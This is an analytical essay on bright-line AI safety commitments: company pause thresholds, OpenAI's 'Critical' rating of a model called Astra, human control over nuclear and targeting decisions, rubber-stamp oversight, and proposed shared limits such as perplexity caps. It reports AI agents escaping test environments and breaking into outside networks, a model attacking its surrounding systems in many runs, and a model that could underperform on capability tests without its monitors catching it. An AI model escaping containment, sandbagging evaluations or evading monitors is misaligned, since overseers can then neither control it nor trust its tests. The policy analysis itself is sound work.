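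The new policy at first alarmed Williams and Freund, but they came to view it more favorably. In their view, keeping the promise would have meant either falling behind or using the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about its models. They had never thought a pause likely. Still, they saw two drawbacks: Anthropic can now release a dangerous model without breaking a well-known promise, and a report of high risk will alarm the public less than a company stopping work. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They argued that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI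 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI first published its own if-then policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. The second version (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical," for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

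OpenAI rates a model Critical for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for example in four weeks.

The lagging indicator would trigger only after the acceleration had lasted "several months." If that means six months, then at five times the 2024 pace the company would make two and a half years' worth of progress, or about six new generations of models, before it had to stop. By then the models doing the research would be far more capable than the ones that started the acceleration. The framework's stated concern is that such an acceleration could outrun people's ability to oversee it, and that could happen before the indicator triggers.

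The leading indicator could come sooner, but the framework doesn't name a test for it, and executives could argue for a long time over whether an agent was really better than their best scientists. A model that tripled the pace of research might trigger neither indicator. It would probably be at the High level, where the framework requires stronger security but no pause, though OpenAI does say that models it expects to reach Critical call for extreme caution. Stopping when the pace of research doubled, or when a fixed share of research was done without human involvement, would leave more time to react but might also stop work that was still safe.

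For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. The required response was again to halt development, but only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself would decide what was adequate, whereas even the EU's finance ministers could not vote on measures against their own country. A group of OpenAI's leaders advises on the decision, its top management makes it, and a committee of its board oversees the process.

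The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but the requirement to stay more protective does little to limit OpenAI if the competitor has almost no safeguards.

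### What OpenAI did when Astra reached "Critical"

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It acted without waiting for certainty, which was more cautious than its framework strictly required. But it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

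OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The evidence included a test of whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of solving its assigned problem. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. On September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

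Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what it had promised to halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reached Critical, to give the company time to work out further protections. On that reading, OpenAI complied only in part, since work that met the new controls continued. But the halt was supposed to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so a company that wrote them before or on the day of the finding would never have to stop. OpenAI can therefore reasonably claim to have followed the text. A bright line should let outsiders recognize a breach, but an outsider who saw Astra's development continue on August 8 could not have told whether it was one.

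The threshold still had effects. After the August finding, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that this monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Because OpenAI had published its definition of Critical years earlier, outsiders could compare the announcement with it.

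Future thresholds may be harder to apply. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on capability tests without being caught. The model did this under instructions, and OpenAI found that overall it respected safety restrictions more than its predecessor did. But an if-then commitment relies on tests to show when its condition has been met. A model that hid its abilities on its own initiative could cross a threshold without anyone knowing the promise applied.

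### Whether the threshold caused the pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. In September one of its models again reached an outside network from a restricted environment. OpenAI paused some of its work after each incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, describes the first pause. Fortune reported that the company had never before paused development for safety reasons.

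| What OpenAI paused | What prompted it | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain training of its newest models, for two weeks | The July incident | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| Astra work that fell short of new security controls, from August 7 | The finding that Astra might be Critical | Each activity had to meet the controls |
| Its largest planned training run, until August 28 | The July incident and the Astra finding | New safety and security requirements |
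| Training, evaluation and tool use of its newest models, until October 1 | The September incident | New barriers, and a fresh training run in place of the one involved |

The order of events suggests that the July incident, rather than the threshold, caused OpenAI's two-week pause. Before OpenAI reached its finding on Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told reporters that the incident forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. *Path to Astra* also places the pause after the incident and explains that OpenAI used it to secure its training systems. The threshold might have seemed to be the cause because OpenAI's August announcement mentioned the incident and the Astra finding together, and the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. The framework did not require a pause after an incident of this kind, so managers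 must have decided on it themselves.

The September pause depended even more clearly on judgment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to a September 20 incident involving an internal research model. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient and released it, so the pause did not follow from a new finding about a threshold. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI considered the September incident less serious than the earlier one and did not rule out further pauses. Only the partial pause of August 7 was clearly triggered by the threshold.

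These pauses are evidence that a company can stop without having bound itself to do so. Anthropic provided further evidence in 2026, when it paused some training even though its policy no longer contained a promise to pause. In August it maintained that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by late September it had paused non-essential training after similar incidents in outside tests of its own models, and had moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, 北京商报 reports.

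But the pauses were short, and the companies could choose when to end them. The case for precommitment rests on longer, more expensive pauses, during which managers are increasingly tempted to resume. A two-week training delay costs far less than waiting a year for safeguards that nobody knows how to build. The managers also had unusually strong reasons to act, because their systems had already broken into other companies and the public knew about it. The record doesn't show what they would do if tests suggested a serious danger before anything had gone wrong, which is the situation if-then commitments are meant for.

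The incidents were easier to establish than threshold crossings. Experts could debate for weeks whether a model could attack "many" hardened systems, but a break-in leaves victims and records. A company could promise in advance to stop training whenever one of its systems reaches an outside network without permission, and to resume only when an independent reviewer agrees. OpenAI twice stopped training for this reason without having promised to. Such a rule would apply only after a failure, so it could not replace safeguards against a catastrophic first incident, but it could catch smaller failures while people were still able to respond.

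### OpenAI's rules after August

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on August 18, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra already seemed to have reached Critical by then. The company said it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as release.

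In late September, OpenAI published guidelines that would shift the burden of proof to developers. Under a capability threshold, work continues unless someone shows that a model has become dangerous. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should instead have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

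Requiring a safety case could be stricter than a threshold, because not knowing what a model can do becomes a reason to wait. It would help in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, where the company could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. But there is no simple way to tell whether a safety case is good enough. The stem-cell society similarly replaced the 14-day limit with case-by-case review, but the reviewers did not have to come from the laboratory that wanted to do the research. If OpenAI's managers judge the company's own safety cases, they will face the same temptations as before.

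Another new rule is much closer to a bright line. Campbell (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that OpenAI will no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company's strongest models were continually testing the barriers around training, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector with access to the network records could check the internet rule without measuring how capable a model is or guessing how dangerous it might become. But the rule is so far self-imposed, and OpenAI can withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

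## Decisions reserved for humans in war and law

A capability threshold is of little use when nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. A rule that reserves a decision for people avoids this problem because it applies no matter how capable the AI system becomes. Governments and campaigners have proposed such rules, most of them short enough to state in one sentence, for launching nuclear weapons, choosing whom to kill in war and holding public office. But a machine can do nearly all the work of a decision and leave a person only to approve it.

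### The decision to use nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country was about to give AI that control. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start.

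Like the 14-day rule for embryos in its early years, the statement required no sacrifice from anyone. Leaders also have an unusually strong motive to defend it, since few would want to give up the decision to launch nuclear weapons. But a leader who fears dying in a surprise attack might be willing to. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead, although by most accounts it still left the last step to officers in a bunker.

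Congress took a similar position in the defense act it passed in December 2024. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a policy statement, not a prohibition with penalties. A stricter bill from 2023 did not pass. It would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

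The UN General Assembly addressed the subject in a December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which quotes two earlier commitments and goes further than either.

| Who made the statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|
| The United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| France and the United Kingdom | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
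| The UN General Assembly | The systems for nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in them |

The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, sets out their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The American, British and French governments objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to these systems, and China's reasoning was similar.

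Britain and France opposed the resolution even though it cites their own promise with approval, so a vote against it does not mean that a government wants machines to launch missiles. The two countries seem willing to reserve the launch decision for people, but not to let other countries set rules for the systems around it. The resolution is not binding. On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

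### Warning and advice

The American and Chinese wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. As RSIS explains, nuclear command systems also watch for attacks, prepare plans, manage forces and transmit orders. AI could take over most of this work while a president still made the decision.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Petrov's job was to judge the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. A government could therefore replace him with an AI system today without breaking the promise made in Lima to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

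Suppose a satellite warning system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. Over a thousand years, it would produce on average 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real. If a separate radar wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred, then on average one false alarm and one real attack will pass both checks, and the chance rises to about 50 percent. The second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first. If the same AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, it may make the same mistake twice, and a president with a few minutes to decide may have no way to find out.

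The French and British wording is better in this respect because it includes actions that inform the decision. Biden's administration used similar language about its own forces in October 2024, repeating that a human should stay "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). However, this wider line is harder to apply, because software already filters radar signals and nobody would want an officer to read the raw data. Somebody therefore has to decide which actions are "critical," and foreign observers cannot check that choice because governments keep the details of these systems secret.

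### Weapons that choose their targets

Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to ban those that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people, and to regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). A stricter and clearer rule would forbid any weapon from selecting and attacking a target unless a person had approved that target.

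The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, but it does not ban them. An observer who learned that a drone had picked its own target could tell at once that it had broken a stricter rule against weapons doing so, but to tell whether it had broken the Pentagon's rule, the observer would need to know what the commander had known about the area, the weapon and the likely targets.

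There is a reasonable case for the flexible standard. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself because a sailor approving each shot might be too slow. A ban on every machine-selected target would need an exception for such weapons from the start. A ban on selecting people as targets would not need that exception, and it comes closer to the difference in kind that Schelling recommended. But machines can mistake one kind of target for the other. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet.

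Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Support for limits is broad. In a General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution looking toward negotiations and 5 opposed it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign counted 163 supporters for a follow-up resolution a year later. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the countries in the convention's Geneva talks agreed on a text defining these weapons in September 2026.

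The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement on killer robots to begin by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to start them at a conference in Geneva that November. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to make it binding. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome.

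The convention works by consensus, so the states most likely to build these weapons can veto a rule against them. In Weingast's model, citizens can unite against a ruler without the ruler's permission, but here the large majority of states that agrees on a limit cannot adopt it over the objection of even one member. The majority could instead negotiate a separate treaty, as governments did in 1997 to ban landmines after campaigners met the same obstacle. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still make their use shameful and discourage companies from supplying parts, but at first it would mainly bind the countries least likely to build them.

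Delay also makes the line harder to draw. Activists told the Associated Press that armies have already used drones that can strike targets independently, though only in a few cases. Once many armies depend on such drones, negotiators will have to ask them to give up a weapon rather than promise not to acquire one.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also try to maintain a bright line through its terms of sale. The robot maker Boston Dynamics, for example, prohibits customers from weaponizing its general-purpose robots, as Righetti and Boulanin (2026) note in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*. Anthropic tried this approach with a customer much more powerful than itself.

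In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military began using its model, Claude, on classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill without a person involved. In late February it rejected a final demand to give up the exceptions, the same week it removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. President Donald Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The laws behind that label are meant to exclude suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on government systems.

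Pentagon officials said they did not want to do either of the things Anthropic feared, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to letting a supplier decide. Unlike a company's executives, elected leaders answer to voters for how the country fights, and a commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask whether a contract allows the next step. The government also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, because a company that disapproved of an operation might change how its software behaved.

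These arguments are a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. They are a weaker reason to label a company a security risk, which can also drive military contractors away from it. The government said it had no interest in the two uses. If so, the exceptions would have hardly restricted officials, but Anthropic also had little need to demand them. The dispute was over who could enforce the limit. Officials can rewrite the Pentagon policies on autonomous weapons that bind them, but changing a contract would have required Anthropic's consent.

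The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

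Anthropic kept to its line, and in March its executives told a court that the government's response could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. The Pentagon still had a supplier, because OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said its terms also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, but it accepted any lawful use. A government can go around one company that refuses, much as the commissioners at Indian Springs went around the Creek council by finding other people to sign. To prevent this, the main suppliers would all have to insist on the same terms, but each stands to gain a contract by giving way.

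### Company boards, courts and Albania's virtual minister

Several American states have denied AI a more basic status, legal personhood, which allows an entity such as a corporation to own property, sign contracts and sue. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also covers lakes, plants and the weather, because legislators were reacting to campaigns for the rights of nature as well as to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

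Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, already requires every member of a corporation's board to be a natural person, meaning a human. That rule is easy to check, but it may not be hard to get around. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that a person could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must do whatever a piece of software decides, and then leave the company with no members. The software would then control a legal person, though it would not be one itself. Other lawyers doubt that courts would let such a company survive. A human board could also simply adopt whatever an AI system recommends.

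In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister who would handle public procurement. He promised that contracts would become completely free of corruption. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible to sit in parliament to become ministers, and the president's decree did not appoint Diella as one. It made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Diella therefore had no legal power of its own, and a human official or institution would have to answer for any decision it made on a contract.

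That arrangement respects a line against AI holding office, but a losing bidder still cannot tell from it who chose the winner. Officials might follow Diella's every recommendation, or they might use it to make their own choices look impartial. The second possibility is serious because people build and maintain the software. In December 2025 a court put the director of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender rigging.

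The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records that experts at a December 2025 meeting in London discussed a rule that no AI should decide criminal sanctions. American judges have long used computer scores that estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed these scores at sentencing if the score did not determine the sentence and the judge saw written warnings about its limits. A judge can satisfy the first condition by giving other reasons for the sentence, even if those reasons made no difference to it.

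### When people approve whatever the machine proposes

The Future Society also reports the main objection to all these lines, which is that it will always be difficult to tell whether a person is really deciding or merely "rubber-stamping." In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that military officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. Its sources put the system's error rate at about 10 percent. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the report is right, an officer working at that speed could approve 180 targets an hour, including about 18 mistakes, while still meeting a requirement for human approval.

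Civilian officials often defer to computers too. From 2014, Polish job centers used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. Some lacked the time or feared trouble with their supervisors.

Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that they believed came from an AI system.

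| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

People do not always defer to software. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors override between 49 and 96 percent of computerized drug-safety alerts, largely because so many of the alerts are unimportant. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although they did not know about the fault. They had other information about each family and had done the job before the software arrived. Both conditions may disappear as organizations come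 to rely on AI.

People who overrule the machine may also make things worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that about 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. If accuracy were all that mattered, most of those judges should have followed the algorithm. The case for reserving a decision for people has to rest on something other than accuracy, such as having somebody to hold responsible, or keeping the ability to refuse in case the machine's errors become catastrophic or its aims turn out to be wrong. Officials may lose that ability if they go years without refusing anything.

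### Tests of real human control

The rate at which people overrule an AI system is a poor test of human control. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10, but a careless reviewer who rejects 10 at random has the same 1 percent rate and will usually catch none of the errors. A better test is to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewer finds, as airports already do with baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 planted errors is exercising control, unlike one who catches 2, even if both approve nearly everything else.

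Under guidelines that EU data-protection regulators adopted in 2017, human oversight of an automated decision must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score, even though a bank employee formally approves or refuses the loan. The ruling makes it harder to avoid limits on automated decisions by having a person sign off at the end.

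In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them. He proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. This resembles OpenAI's proposal for safety cases and has the same weakness if the agency evaluates its own evidence.

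Some conditions are easier for an outsider to check. A rule could limit how many decisions one person may approve in an hour, or require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. It could also require that reviewers have a source of information the machine does not control, as Petrov did when ground radar showed nothing. An inspector could verify the first two from time-stamped records. None of these rules guarantees careful thought, but each makes part of "meaningful" control measurable and gives a reviewer a better chance of noticing a mistake.

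Military commanders would have the strongest reasons to resist, because such rules slow down the decisions they want AI to speed up. Planting errors in nuclear warning systems is also risky. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the American air defense command and appeared as a massive Soviet attack. Fighter jets took off before officers established that the other sensors had detected nothing.

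## Proposals for limits shared by companies and governments

A company that keeps to a limit alone can lose a customer to a competitor, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, or fall behind less careful developers, as Anthropic feared when it withdrew its promise to pause. A limit that every leading developer accepted at the same time would avoid both problems. Since September 2025, campaigners, lab employees, heads of government and the companies themselves have called for shared limits, but most have not said where those limits should be. OpenAI came closest to doing so in November 2026, when it proposed a common number for tracking how capable AI models are becoming. Within two weeks, critics and a rival had described several ways to get around it.

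### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly's session in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" international limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some lab employees signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list of organizations.

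By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. They had just extended their talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, by two years. The campaign set the deadline itself and no government had accepted it, so none will be in breach when it passes.

Critics including Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and the policy researcher David Manheim objected that the campaign named no definite lines or pointed to lines that nobody could enforce. The campaign, which Charbel-Raphaël Segerie co-leads, published a reply saying that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions together, and that its examples only show what kinds of limit could win broad agreement.

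Calling for limits before choosing them has some merit, because former presidents, Chinese professors and OpenAI's chief scientist might never have signed the same list of bans. But the parties' interests conflict most over which lines to choose, and a campaign that postpones the choice also postpones that conflict. Until the lines are chosen, there is no particular act that all the signatories have promised to resist.

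The examples also vary in how easy they are to check. One would ban AI systems that deceive people into believing they are talking to a human, and a single recorded conversation could prove a breach. Another would ban systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. An investigator would have to measure how persuasive the system was, trace who was using it, and decide whether the result amounted to manipulation.

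The campaign probably overstates how much governments have already agreed to. One of its examples is a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions or other critical command-and-control decisions, and it says the United States and China have accepted this principle. But the two countries' 2024 statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Calls for a slower pace

In 2026, appeals shifted from banning particular acts to slowing development as a whole. In July, 1,134 lab employees, including OpenAI staff, backed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter asking the American government to pace AI development, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). But the employees can't bind their companies, and American limits wouldn't apply to Chinese developers.

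Pachocki signed that letter too. Later that summer, he wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), made a similar request on the company's behalf. His article, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but gave no figure for either.

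Lehane endorsed two California bills, one to designate independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks and another to set rules for the independence of AI auditors. He also wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems.

On September 21, 2026, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and help with verification. The institution would also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed." The text doesn't define those thresholds, and the states convened would still have to decide whether anyone should stop.

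A week later, Mark Brakel replied for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. His *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) called this an excellent first step but not enough. He wanted countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. He also called for investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

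A limit on recursive self-improvement would address one of the most direct routes to losing control, but it is hard to say where such self-improvement begins. Lehane writes that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, but that AI agents can already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. A lab could move from there to full autonomy in many small steps, each of which hands AI one more experiment or one more decision about what to try next. A ban on full autonomy alone would permit every step short of that, while a ban on any use of AI in AI research would stop work that every leading lab already does.

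On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits and protections against AI systems unintentionally getting into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) critically summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

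In November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| Proposal | Common limit | Who would check | Who is missing |
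|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | None endorsed, only examples | Left to a future agreement | Governments, and most leading labs as companies |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | None | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a new international institution | The United States, China, Britain and France |
| White House accord | Voluntary standards for the labs to establish | Independent auditors | Other governments |
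| Paris Call | None | Outside testers "where appropriate" | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

The United States and China, home to the strongest developers, have not joined either of the declarations by governments. In Cason and Mui's experiments, a promise to resist was most useful when it came from the player who stood to profit from a breach. Kenya, Iceland and Moldova can add to the pressure, but a developer deciding whether to cross a line will care much more about what the American and Chinese governments would do.

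### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On November 22, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs track their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This would give these general appeals a numerical measure, and he published OpenAI's scores. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

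Suppose that a text continues with three particular words, and that a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing each one. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root, 1/4, is the model's typical probability for the right word. The model's perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

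Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they call log-perplexity or loss. Lower is better, and the loss is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Researchers also count tokens, the short pieces a model divides text into, instead of whole words.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, although he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. This is a perplexity of about 2, meaning a model would typically give the right next token a probability of about one half. The figure applies to OpenAI's own computer code, and code is more predictable than most prose.

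He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He did not propose 0.7 as the limit. Altman and Brockman add that later limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to Constantin, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

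Perplexity has advantages as a limit. Developers measure it continually during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so a lab could stop a run when it reached the agreed number. Tests for dangerous abilities usually come later, after the company has spent the money and has a model it wants to use. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, not just larger computers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss, the measure from which perplexity is calculated, an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

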